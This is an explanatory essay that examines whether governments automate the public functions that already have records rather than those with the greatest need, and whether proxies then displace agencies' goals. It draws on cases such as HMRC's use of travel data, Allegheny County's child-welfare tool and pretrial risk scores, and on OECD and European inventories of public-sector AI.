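# Do governments automate the public functions that have data instead of those that need it?

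## What the claim says

Critics say that officials automate the public functions for which records already exist, rather than those where help matters most or mistakes do least harm. A public function is a task the state carries out, such as paying a benefit, patrolling a district or auditing a tax return. Automating it means giving all or part of the task to a program, which may apply fixed rules, compare records, make predictions or draft text. Critics add that once a system is running, officials manage what the records measure and lose sight of the result their agency exists to produce.

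A British case shows what they mean. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which generally goes only to people who live in the country. After gaining access to airline passenger records, HMRC suspended payments between August and October 2025 to 23,794 claimants who appeared to have left. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible and cleared 59%, some of them after checking pay records.

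The complaint combines two claims. The *selection claim* is that data availability, more than need or low risk, decides which functions governments automate. The *substitution claim* is that once a function is automated, a proxy replaces the mission goal, which is the result the agency exists to produce. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody records. Arrests, for example, are a common proxy for crime, while the mission goal of a police force is public safety.

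Either claim can hold without the other. HMRC may have gone after claimants abroad because the airline records came within its reach. Yet in a 2024 pilot its staff treated a travel match only as a lead and checked pay records before they opened an enquiry, so the aim of paying the right people still governed what they did. (HMRC moved that check to the end of the process when it scaled up.)

An older case from New York is a better example of substitution without selection. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe how modellers helped the city decide which fire stations to close. Deaths, injuries and property damage were rare and depended on many things the fire department could not control. The modellers therefore measured success by response time, the gap between the alarm and the truck's arrival, which lieutenants could record with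 stopwatches. Existing data can hardly explain why the city took up the question, since the response times had to be collected. Response time still replaced deaths, injuries and damage as the measure of success, and uncooperative firefighters fudged the times.

The two claims also need different tests. To check the selection claim, a researcher has to compare functions, including those that officials did not automate, but following one function is enough to check whether its proxy and mission goal diverge, as the substitution claim predicts.

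### Administrative data and data availability

Most of the records at issue are administrative data, which an agency holds because it ran a service. ADR UK's guide for researchers, *Getting started with administrative data*, gives schools, the health service, the courts and the benefits system as typical sources. In *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data*, the statistician David Hand (2018) cites the OECD's definition of administrative data as data originally collected for a purpose other than statistics, and describes them as typically "the side effect of some operational exercise".

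That origin limits who appears in the records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania built a tool to predict child abuse and neglect from the files of welfare offices, the county jail and public health insurance, among others. Levy and colleagues point out that the county had no such files on families who could pay for private care.

Data availability has four parts, and an agency can have some without the others. The simplest is whether the data exist. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 200 government uses of AI, attributes the scarcity of AI in civil service reform to sparse records of employees' skills, job demands and performance.

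The next factor is legal access. Tax authorities hold abundant structured data, but the OECD reports that the law on taxpayer records keeps most of these authorities on older rule-based systems. HMRC opened talks about travel data in 2021, but the two departments involved did not identify a legal basis until 2023. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) describe a team that wanted to analyse public consultations with AI but waited more than a year while several departments aligned their privacy notices.

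Data that exist may still be unusable. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025), a taxonomy of obstacles, lists inconsistent and incomplete records, missing documentation, a lack of standard formats, and difficulty telling whether two entries refer to the same person or thing. Clean records can also be misleading. HMRC's travel data recorded passengers' intention to travel, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left.

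Outcomes are often the hardest data to get. A system that learns from past cases needs records of how they turned out, and so does anyone who wants to check the system. Allegheny County had no direct measure of child maltreatment, so its modellers used repeat reports and foster care placements as proxies. The first depends on neighbours, teachers and others who file reports, and the second depends on the county agency and the courts. Levy and colleagues add that reports in the county fell disproportionately on Black and biracial families.

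### What each kind of software requires

Fixed rules need the least data. Programmers turn a written policy into code, which then needs only the facts of the current case. Those facts must fit the fields on a form, though. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, recount how an assessor entered "no foot problems" for an amputee on a form that determined whether sick people got a state-funded carer. Because fixed rules require no record of past outcomes, an agency can use them for years without learning whether they work.

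Record matching needs two sets of records that share enough details, such as names, birth dates or national insurance numbers, to link entries about the same person. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* covers a programme that compares records from councils, police, health bodies and others across the UK. A match is only a lead, and under the notice nobody may assume fraud until a person has investigated. Officials use the confirmed results of past investigations to refine the matching, but it can run without those results.

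Predictive models need all four parts of data availability. They learn from the inputs and outcomes of many past cases, and the outcome a model learns to predict is called its target. The target may be a past human decision, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks, or an event such as a further arrest. In most cases, Barocas and colleagues write, decision makers settle on a "target of convenience", for which data is easily accessible. Their example is arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime because many crimes never come to light and police choose whom to arrest for the ones that do. Even with a perfect record of crime, predicting where it will happen would not be the same as preventing it.

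Most predictive systems produce a risk score, a number used to rank people, claims or places for attention. Officials then act on the cases above some cut-off. A false positive is a person or case that the system wrongly flags. False positives can look common or rare depending on the denominator, and an agency can truthfully quote either figure. HMRC, for example, used matching and not a score to identify Child Benefit claims to suspend. The National Audit Office reports that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims, roughly 14,000, as eligible. Those cases are about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit.

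Good accuracy does not rule out substitution. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a model can miss the intended quantity and still pass when evaluators test it against the same proxy it learned from. But people who write rules by hand also stray from their goals. Barocas and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, where local authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities rarely stated their reasons. Building a predictive model at least forces someone to name a target, which others can then object to.

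An agency can use a language model without any past cases of its own, because the model has learned from very large collections of general text. For answers about its own rules, the agency must still supply documents that software can search. The UK guidelines describe preparing these by splitting texts into passages and converting each into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. Checking the answers remains a problem, because the agency still needs recorded outcomes to find out whether it should have adopted the model. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports on a project to prepare Britain's legislation and case law for AI, whose team concluded that the biggest opportunity for government lay in evaluating what AI systems produce.

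### Need, risk and an invented agency

The selection claim compares functions, so need and risk must be measured in units comparable across functions. Need is the harm or unmet demand a function leaves each year, multiplied by the share that better performance would remove. For example, the Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* reports that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, only partly because of difficult paperwork. The need for a tool that simplifies forms is therefore some fraction of that sum, and the Beeck Center does not estimate the fraction.

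Need has to be judged independently of the data an agency holds. If a function counted as low-need whenever its records were poor, no agency could be found to have neglected a function for lack of data.

Risk is the expected harm from a system's mistakes in a year, calculated as the number of people affected multiplied by the harm to each. Lists of risk types don't measure this. The OECD found potential operational risks in 93% of its 200 cases and potential ethical risks in 56%, but such labels apply equally to a faulty chatbot and a wrongful debt notice.

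Take an invented benefits agency with money to automate one of three tasks. All the figures are made up.

| Invented task | Harm left (£m a year) | Share a good system removes | Need (£m) | Risk (£m) | Data parts in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag possible overpayments | 20 | 40% | 8 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Rank home-care requests by urgency | 60 | 30% | 18 | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Find people entitled to a benefit who do not claim it | 100 | 30% | 30 | 1 | 1 of 4 |

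The risk column is based on assumed errors. The overpayment system wrongly flags 3,000 people, at a cost of £1,000 each. The home-care system ranks 2,000 urgent requests too low, at a cost of £5,000 each. The search for non-claimants sends 20,000 letters to people who don't qualify, and each loses £50 worth of time. The agency has all the data it needs to look for overpayments, including the results of past investigations. Its home-care requests are in handwritten notes. The tax authority holds the incomes of people who never applied, but the agency has no right to see them, the two sets of records share no identifier, and nobody has recorded who would have qualified.

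An agency picks overpayments if it ranks by data, and non-claimants if it ranks by need or by lowest risk. The money values are disputable, especially the £5,000 for a person who waits too long for care, but non-claimants still rank first on need unless the numbers change a great deal.

With only its present records, though, the agency might reach 5% of the unclaimed money instead of 30%. That would bring in £5m, or £4m after subtracting £1m for errors, compared with a net £5m from chasing overpayments. Chasing overpayments is therefore defensible this year. Whether it still is in year five depends on whether anyone has taken the time to get access to the income records.

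### Three explanations for the same choice

An outsider who knows only that the agency chose overpayments can't tell why. Critics explain such choices by the availability of data. Levy and colleagues argue that the data governments can reach shape which problems they are willing and able to take up, and the OECD calls data availability and quality a key factor in adoption. Cost also favors functions that already have data. *AI cannot predict the future* notes that commercial prediction systems are cheap because they rely on existing data.

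Others accept these facts but see them as sound practice. The OECD encourages governments to begin with uses that bring high benefit at low risk, and the Government Digital Service treats an assessment of the data as the place to start. But the OECD's rule is about benefit and risk, and an assessment can also end in a decision to collect better data, so neither quite amounts to advice to automate where records already exist. Governments also do not always follow the OECD's rule. The OECD's review found AI prevalent in justice and law enforcement, where the risks can be high, and suggested well-structured data and the volume of work as possible reasons.

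That last suggestion belongs to a different explanation, in which governments choose the function for budgetary and political reasons and data only makes automating it possible. The invented agency gets money back when it finds an overpayment and pays money out when it finds a non-claimant, so its finance director might prefer the first task even if the data for both were perfect. Levy and colleagues describe US local governments that have highly visible duties and shrinking transfers from higher levels of government, and are therefore drawn to software that promises more for less. They also note that federal counter-terrorism money after September 2001 spurred local police to develop surveillance programmes. *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists tight resources and the wish to innovate among the reasons AI attracts agencies.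 The Beeck Center treats the large share of US government AI that looks for fraud and non-compliance as the result of a choice about where AI delivers value.

These explanations predict different outcomes when one condition changes and the others stay the same. If automation depends on data availability, a new right to share records should lead to new systems even where need is small. If it depends on budgets, usable records can go unused until someone wants the savings. And if starting with data is sound practice, agencies should later move on to the functions with high need and poor records, and pay to fill the gaps.

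Some kinds of evidence test these predictions better than others. Use-case inventories, which are published lists of the AI or automated systems that governments use, show where systems are concentrated but not which ideas officials rejected. The OECD cautions that its own collection does not generalise, partly because governments may report some functions more readily than others and may no longer think of long-standing systems as AI. Interviews can reveal the rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them, as far as officials remember and will share them.

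Official inquiries and audits use internal documents to trace a single system decision by decision. They tend to begin where someone has already raised a concern, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Simulations show that a proxy could lead a system away from its goal under stated assumptions. Field trials compare places or people with and without a system. They measure its effect on the outcome but provide little evidence of why the agency wanted it. The most direct evidence on the substitution claim comes from auditors who compare a system's results with a separate measure of the mission goal, which is possible only if someone has collected that measure.

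## Why an agency might follow its data, and when it should

An agency can drift towards automating the functions it has records for, without any official deciding that data matters more than need, partly because those functions cost less to automate. An agency that has run a service for years has already paid to collect the past cases and outcomes that a predictive model needs. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* that when New York City updated the software that advises judges on whom to release before trial, most of the cost was labour. Engineers extracted records from a state database and linked them to files that the courts and the city's pretrial agency already held. Testing whether a new kind of help works costs more, because researchers have to run an experiment and may wait years for the outcomes.

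An agency can automate a function without having its own data. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that jurisdictions without the data or staff to train a model often use a public one or buy one from a vendor. This lets more agencies automate the same function, but it does little for functions for which nobody has collected data.

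Officials must next get approval to spend. The UK government's 2019 guidance, *Assessing if artificial intelligence is the right solution*, advises them to start with what users need, then check whether they have a lot of data containing the right information and whether the task is large and repetitive. To win a budget, they can run an initial analysis on their data and build the business case around a small proof of concept. A team whose records contain a measurable target can do all this before it asks for much money. In the invented benefits agency, analysts could test an overpayment model on past investigations and report how many known overpayments it caught. Colleagues who wanted to find people missing out on a benefit would have nothing to test. So although the checklist starts with need, only projects with suitable data are likely to meet all of its criteria.

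Estimates of what software could take over also favor high-volume, routine work. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) looks for complex but repetitive decisions across UK central government, and the OECD cites the institute's estimate that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions, saving 1,200 person-years of work a year. This approach will miss rare decisions with grave consequences, however badly an agency makes them.

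Early results can then attract more money. Ludwig and colleagues note that a promising pilot of smaller school classes in Indiana led to a large experiment in Tennessee, and they want governments to choose which algorithms to develop in a similar way. That favours projects that can show a result. The American Interest essay *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) warns that performance measurement schemes often seem to prove their worth on easy targets, such as hospital infection rates, and then spread to work they measure badly. Money does not reliably follow results, though. The OECD finds that government AI projects often remain pilots because agencies struggle to scale up the successful ones.

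### The case for using the records you have

The best-known defence of relying on existing records comes from economics. *Prediction Policy Problems*, a 2015 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether rain dances cause rain. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

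The economists write the difference as an equation. A policymaker chooses an action X₀ and receives a payoff π, which depends on the action and on an outcome Y:

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct value, given the outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot if it rains, so valuing it requires a forecast of Y. The second term is the change the action causes in the outcome, multiplied by what that change is worth. This term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. A rain dance has no direct value, so only the second term matters for it.

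Researchers usually need an experiment, or something close to one, to learn whether an action changes an outcome, but a forecast only has to be accurate on new cases. An agency can therefore fit a forecast to whatever records it happened to keep, without knowing why the inputs are correlated with the outcome. Machine learning suits forecasting because it accepts estimates that are somewhat off on average if they vary less from sample to sample. Suppose a standard regression estimates the effect of one factor at 1, give or take 0.001, and of another at 4, give or take 10. The regression uses the 4 anyway, but shrinking it, perhaps to zero, would make the forecast more accurate.

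Their worked example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so an operation does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The economists used data on 98,090 people who had the surgery in 2010, training a model on two-thirds of them and testing it on the rest. The model used 3,305 variables from insurance claims dated before the operation. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24% of the tenth the model rated riskiest. Giving those patients' operations to eligible people at ordinary risk would have averted 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

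Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by looking at what it would replace. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) they study US waiting lists for housing vouchers and the formulas that fund schools. Officials there usually choose a few attributes to prioritize, turn measures such as income into categories, and decide by hand how the categories combine, rather than judging each person freely. Power and stigma can influence each of these choices. In the McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, Johnson notes that points systems for vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, which suggests that groups campaigning for elderly or disabled people have more political power.

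Because so much depends on which category a person is placed in, officials require paperwork to keep out people who do not qualify, and the paperwork also keeps out people who do. In *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, Johnson and Zhang (2019) give the example of school districts' procedures for certifying a child's disability, which some parents are better able to get through than others. A model that drew on records the state already holds could spare families some of that work, but it would help only families who appear in the records. Allegheny County's child welfare tool has the same limit.

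Ludwig and colleagues make the strongest claim for returns. They divide what a policy is worth to the people it affects by its cost to the government after savings. The ratio is infinite when the government saves more than it spends, which they find for algorithms in pretrial release, medical testing, workplace safety inspections and college course selection. For pretrial release in New York, an earlier simulation had found up to 40% fewer detentions with no increase in crime or missed court dates. The economists assume that judges would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. A stay in the city's jail averages 115 days at about $1,500 a day, and they assume the city would actually save a fifth of that cost. The savings come to $34.5 million a year, so the ratio is infinite as long as the software costs less. These are projections, and the tool's formal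 evaluation was still under way. Ludwig's own research centre helped to build the tool.

They say the returns are high because officials often rank cases badly and software costs little to run again. They consider a project suitable if it has many cases, a great deal of information about each, and an important decision that depends on a prediction. Plentiful data is thus one condition for a good project. But economists can calculate such returns only where data exist, so a list of high returns cannot show that functions without data would have yielded less. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own list of promising uses, which they call biased by what they imagine to be predictable.

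The OECD advises governments to start with high-benefit, low-risk uses. But it also says that most governments can't measure results, including spending efficiency, service quality and potential harms, well enough to know which uses those are. An agency that can't compare benefits will tend to choose uses by feasibility, which it can judge.

A better reason than convenience for first automating functions with good records is that an agency with records of outcomes can discover when its system is failing and stop it. This limits the damage while the agency learns, provided that officials use the records to check the system and later pay to build records for functions that have none.

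### When an accurate forecast is not enough

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) respond directly to the economists in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This excludes hand-written eligibility rules. It also excludes software that sends patrols to districts, because those decisions are about places. Their argument therefore covers only part of what governments automate.

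To find out how common the practice is, they read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine learning conference and descriptions of data science competitions. They found 47 possible examples and picked eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and serious for the people concerned. They then drew up seven objections and found concrete or partial evidence for each one in all eight cases. This supports their view that the problems recur, but it can't show how often predictive systems fail, because they chose consequential cases, counted evidence from closely related systems as partial support, and included private products such as a hiring platform and a lender's credit model.

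The most basic objection about data is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because of a planned move to another city. Prediction can also narrow the responses an agency considers. An agency that starts with data on missed court dates may predict which defendants will miss theirs and detain them, without ever considering reminders, which also reduce missed dates.

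Another objection is target-construct mismatch, the gap between an agency's goal and the proxy its model predicts. For example, a model may predict the cost of care in place of medical need. Social scientists routinely use imperfect proxies, but mostly to describe groups. When an agency uses one to decide about a person, that person bears the whole error.

Records also reflect what the agency was already doing. A model of hospital readmissions learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they did better. A hospital that acted on the prediction would withdraw the care that had lowered their risk. Models developed elsewhere can also fit local conditions poorly. Some jurisdictions use a pretrial tool developed from 1.5 million cases in 300 places, although their own rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the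 rate in those cases. As a result, the tool's thresholds lead to too many detentions.

Wang and colleagues grant that umbrella problems could exist but report finding none among the cases they studied. They think even the joint replacement example fails. The model predicts who will die and assumes that everyone at a given risk would gain equally from surgery. It was trained only on people who had the operation, and nearly four patients would have lost their place for each futile operation averted. The economists had partly anticipated this by checking signs of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, which did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Wang and colleagues object less to a rule that reallocated only the riskiest 1% of operations. The remaining dispute is over how many wrongly postponed operations are acceptable, which no forecast can settle.

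They would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy a system. Their list of 27 questions, with two to five for each objection, is meant for both officials and campaigners who oppose a system. The paper's central issues are what to predict, how the prediction should inform a decision, how that decision serves the agency's goal, and whether the data match the people affected. They set a higher bar for public bodies, for severe consequences, for burdens such as detention, and for decisions where the person has no alternative provider. Anyone whose system fails the test has other options, including a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. They also defend rules that rank people by category. When US vaccine supplies were short in the pandemic, the public could understand and dispute a rule that put health workers and older people first, and individuals could plan around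 it.

Defenders of predictive tools agree with critics that a good score on old data is not enough to justify using a model, but they dispute the critics' conclusion. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, says that machine learning is valuable only if its users are clear about how predictions lead to decisions and what those decisions are supposed to achieve. Ludwig and colleagues accept that past records cannot show how officials will respond to a new tool, and that badly designed algorithms can be disastrous. They conclude that governments should fund more development and careful trials. Critics would presume a system illegitimate until its developer answers the objections, while defenders see it as a promising investment to test.

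### Choosing the problem before the data

Liu and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop in Canada, and its authors include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan from one camp and Zhang from the other. They describe how a team with plenty of data may be tempted to train candidate models on whatever outcomes the data contain and proceed if one is accurate enough, which closely matches the selection claim. They recommend settling the problem, the goals and the likely risks with the people involved before anyone looks at data. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* gives public bodies much the same advice and adds that a simpler solution may be enough.

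The paper's technical core is a contrast between two ways of deciding whom to help. Y(0) is a person's outcome without help, and Y(1) is their outcome with help. An agency can target risk, helping the people whose expected Y(0) is worst, or target effect, helping those with the largest expected gain, Y(1) − Y(0).

In a hypothetical example, an agency has one place on a training course and two jobseekers who could take it. Without the course, the first has an 80% chance of still being out of work in a year and the second a 50% chance. The course would cut those chances to 78% and 30%. An agency that targets risk would give the place to the first person and cut their chance of unemployment by 2 percentage points, while one that targets the effect of the course would choose the second and cut theirs by 20.

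Liu and colleagues cite a real example of this mismatch. A US programme scored unemployment claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefit, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, similarly concludes from a formal model of an employment service that even a perfect predictor of unemployment may not produce the best assignments.

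An agency can estimate risk from records of people who received no help. To estimate the effect of helping, it needs records of comparable people who did and did not receive help, and those records must include whatever led caseworkers to help some and not others. Caseworkers often rely on impressions, such as a person's manner, that they never write down. An agency can therefore have all four parts of data availability for predicting an outcome and still lack the data it needs to decide what to do about it.

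Liu and colleagues point to work showing that prediction alone is still enough when some available action improves the outcome for everyone. An agency may also help the worst-off first because it thinks that fair, even if others would gain more, but Liu and colleagues want it to defend that choice on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* offers a middle course, in which models predict what would happen under each possible decision, so that policymakers and caseworkers who disagree about values can still argue from the same forecasts. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, ask how ranking people for scarce help itself affects the results, a question that research on the tools' accuracy and fairness has largely overlooked.

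An agency should follow its data when the decision already depends on a forecast, officials know how their response will affect the people it reaches, the model predicts something close to the agency's goal, and the people in the records resemble the people affected. The hypothetical overpayment model meets the first condition. Whether it meets the last depends on whether past investigators picked claims at random or focused on the kinds of claimant they already suspected.

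### Three histories behind the same system

When an agency automates a function that has rich records, the records may not be the reason, because three different histories can lead to the same system.

The data may come first. A health insurer's billing system records costs, an analyst notices that they are easy to predict, and someone builds a tool to predict them. The claim that governments choose what to automate based on the data they already have assumes this order.

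In another, a political decision creates both the records and the software. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development required cities with federal housing money to assess homeless people in a standard way, so that the most vulnerable would get priority. Many cities then adopted a free questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which produces the data as a caseworker fills it in during a conversation that can last an hour. Similarly, when New Jersey all but abolished cash bail in 2017, it also required judges to consider an algorithmic risk assessment.

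In the third history, long scrutiny of poor people produces both the records and the wish to automate. Wang and colleagues draw on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's work on Allegheny County, where parents who relied on public services, even ones unrelated to childcare, were more likely to be flagged. Flagged families then attracted closer attention, which made the county more likely to remove a child, and a removal seemed to confirm the score. On this account, officials are working from an older decision about whom to watch, whether they are using the data because it is available or because they want to police the poor.

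In all three cases, an inventory taken after launch would show a system with plentiful records. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs dates, or a change that affects only one of the possible causes.

| What a researcher might observe | If data come first | If politics comes first | If past surveillance comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency gains new records while political priorities stay the same | New systems appear wherever the records are usable | Little changes | New systems appear mostly in programmes that already monitor poor people |
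| Ministers demand action on a function with no records | Little happens until records turn up | The agency pays to create records and then automates | The agency extends monitoring it already does |
| An agency holds equally good records on rich and poor | It automates both | It automates whichever group politicians single out | It automates scrutiny of the poor first |

HMRC's use of travel data shows that cases can be hard to sort. Border officials had the passenger records for their own reasons, which fits the first history, but HMRC asked for them two years before anyone had identified a legal basis, which fits the second. Tax also suits the comparison in the last row, because tax authorities hold detailed records on people at every income. But legislators have restricted how those records can be used, so a difference between tax and welfare might reflect political choice even where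 it looks like a shortage of data.

### How a measure replaces a goal

The substitution claim is older than computers. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat the means of their work as its purpose, which sociologists call goal displacement. A large organisation needs predictable conduct, so it writes general rules. Merton explains in a passage from *Sociological Theory* that these rules oblige officials to keep sorting individual problems into categories by set criteria. Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority reward officials who keep to the rules. In time they care about the rules for their own sake, and in Merton's phrase "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They find it hard to adjust when a case does not fit the rules.

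Merton's account concerns the official's career, while the political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at managers. His book *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* argues that a public agency cannot keep its surplus for its members, cannot move staff and money as it likes, and must serve goals that others choose. Its managers therefore attend to legislatures, courts and interest groups, and the agency's constraints drive them more than its tasks do. A figure that satisfies a legislature is useful to such a manager whether or not it reflects progress on the agency's mission. For example, an agency may not keep the savings from a fraud model, but it can report them. Wilson's remedy for police forces, set out in an essay for a US Bureau of Justice Statistics volume on performance measures, was to build measures from the bottom up, starting from residents' wish for safe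 and orderly neighbourhoods rather than from the crime rate.

People may also change their behavior in response to the measures an agency uses. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and Wang and colleagues word it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their best example is a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, and so less reason to look after the kidneys they had. The planners rejected the proposal partly for that reason. Some pretrial risk scores are open to cruder gaming because they depend on whether defendants agree with statements such as "a hungry person has a right to steal", and defendants can guess which answer will help them.

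Together, these ideas explain how the substitution could happen. The invented agency wants to pay people what they are entitled to, but its model learns from overpayments that past investigators confirmed. After a year the manager reports how much money the model recovered, because the finance ministry asks for that figure. Investigators' results count towards the figure, so they prefer cases that are easy to confirm, such as claimants with missing paperwork. The next version of the model learns from those cases and sends investigators more of them. Claimants who understand the pattern, including dishonest ones, keep better files. The figures leave out underpayments, so nobody notices that the agency has shifted from paying people correctly to recovering overpayments that are easy to confirm.

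Software strengthens the process in some ways, because it fixes the target in code and applies it to every claim. But staff can resist software more easily than it might seem, and a score they disregard is unlikely to take over an agency's purpose. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, an employment service gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

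Agencies were putting paper rules ahead of their goals long before they used models, so a gap between proxy and mission goal in an automated agency proves little by itself. To support the substitution claim, the gap must have widened after the system started, or be wider than in similar offices that still work by hand.

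## Which functions have been automated: evidence from inventories

Governments and international bodies publish lists of the AI systems that public agencies use. If data availability decides what governments automate, functions with rich, usable records should have the most entries, and functions with poor records should have few, even where need is great. Parts of the lists fit that prediction, but some functions with excellent records have few entries, and the lists leave out much of the older software those functions rely on.

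### The OECD's 200 cases

For its 2025 review, the OECD sorted 200 uses of AI into 11 functions of government. Its staff found them by searching published material, consulting officials in OECD working groups, and drawing on two existing OECD collections, one of which included entries from a worldwide call for innovations. The sample was not random, and the OECD acknowledges that it favours systems already in operation, because more public information exists about them and governments are somewhat more likely to report them.

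The OECD's count of 200 cases includes 45 in public services, 29 in civic participation and open government, 25 in the courts and access to justice, 22 in law enforcement and disaster management, and 21 in the design of regulations. The other six functions are public finance (14), civil service reform (11), procurement (10), anti-corruption work (9), tax (9) and policy evaluation (5). The figure for public services is high partly because the OECD's category spans many organisations, whereas a single authority usually handles tax.

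The OECD's collection contains nine tax cases and eleven from civil service reform. These counts don't reflect the contrast the OECD draws between tax authorities, which have abundant records and a long history of automation, and the civil service, which has little data on its staff and uses little AI.

The discrepancy may arise because governments no longer report some older systems as AI. The OECD thinks such omissions are most likely in fields with a long history of automation, such as tax. It cannot tell how many cases it missed this way, though it did find many older systems. The count of cases therefore adds little to its statement about tax, which rests on its specialists' knowledge of tax authorities. The evidence on the civil service is somewhat better. Private employers increasingly use AI to manage staff, so the nature of the work does not rule out AI, although private firms have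 different employment rules and budgets from governments.

The civil service cases that do exist suggest that data can also affect which part of a function an agency automates. HMRC uses software to score the recorded answers of applicants for junior jobs. Australia's public service commission has tried using an AI system to draft online courses from material it supplies, and Spain's institute for public administration helps officials search its learning resources. Each agency used material it already had or could collect during the task, and none of these uses requires a government-wide record of how well employees do their jobs.

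The data explanation seems to fit policing better than courts. The OECD suggests well-structured records as one reason both have many use cases, but its chapter on obstacles says justice system records are often still on paper. For courts, the OECD's other explanation, caseload, seems stronger. Many court systems have growing backlogs and too few staff, which gives administrators a reason to automate whatever they can. The public prosecution service of Buenos Aires adopted a tool called Prometea in 2017 to take over repetitive legal work, and has since begun exploring ChatGPT to analyse cases and draft decisions. The OECD reports that drafting time fell from an hour to 10 minutes. Plentiful records may matter more in policing, where agencies make more use of machine learning to find patterns and set priorities.

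Civic participation raises a different problem for the selection claim, because the consultation itself produces the data. The OECD partly attributes the 29 cases in this function to the absence of the usual obstacles to obtaining data. Residents' opinions on a government proposal concern public questions, so few privacy or security rules restrict their collection. But officials who use Polis, an online platform that groups similar opinions and finds points of agreement, did not choose consultation because they already had a database of opinions. The OECD adds that the teams who run consultations tend to be among the more innovative in government. It also finds that the functions with the most cases tend to face the public, perhaps because citizens demand more of them or because political leaders want to show visible results. The leaders' motive fits the political explanation and does not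 depend on data.

The OECD also classified the cases by the benefit governments sought, and a case could count under several headings. About 31% aimed to make analytical work more productive, and 25% to detect improper transactions or threats to integrity. Only 9% automated mundane tasks, such as grouping similar appeals in Brazil's tax courts or processing invoices in Finland. The OECD suggests that governments may be turning AI towards more complex work, or may be neglecting the repetitive work that takes up much of their employees' time. Another possible explanation is that ordinary software took over many repetitive tasks long ago, which a search for AI would not find.

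A survey for the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) covers four broad activities in 36 member countries, excluding the United States and Germany. Of these countries, 31 use AI in internal processes, 27 in public services, 13 in policymaking and 12 in oversight. The OECD concludes that AI spreads fastest where data are available and processes are standardised. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the published figures record only whether a country uses AI in each activity, so they cannot be used to compare the quality of a function's data with the number of systems in it. Half the countries also say that evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings informs their decisions to adopt AI, as the budget explanation would predict.

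### Europe and Latin America

The European Commission keeps a larger collection, Public Sector Tech Watch, which relies largely on what governments submit. Arias Sierra, in *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*, analysed the 1,805 AI cases in the collection in March 2026. General public services accounted for 32%, economic affairs 18%, public order and safety 14%, health 11%, social protection 8%, environmental protection 7% and education 4%.

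These categories come from a United Nations classification designed for government spending, and they are too broad to test the OECD's contrast. General public services include much of central administration, including tax collection. Economic affairs cover transport, agriculture and energy. Public order combines police and courts, which seem to differ in the state of their records. To find out whether tax has more systems than personnel management, a researcher would have to recode the cases one by one.

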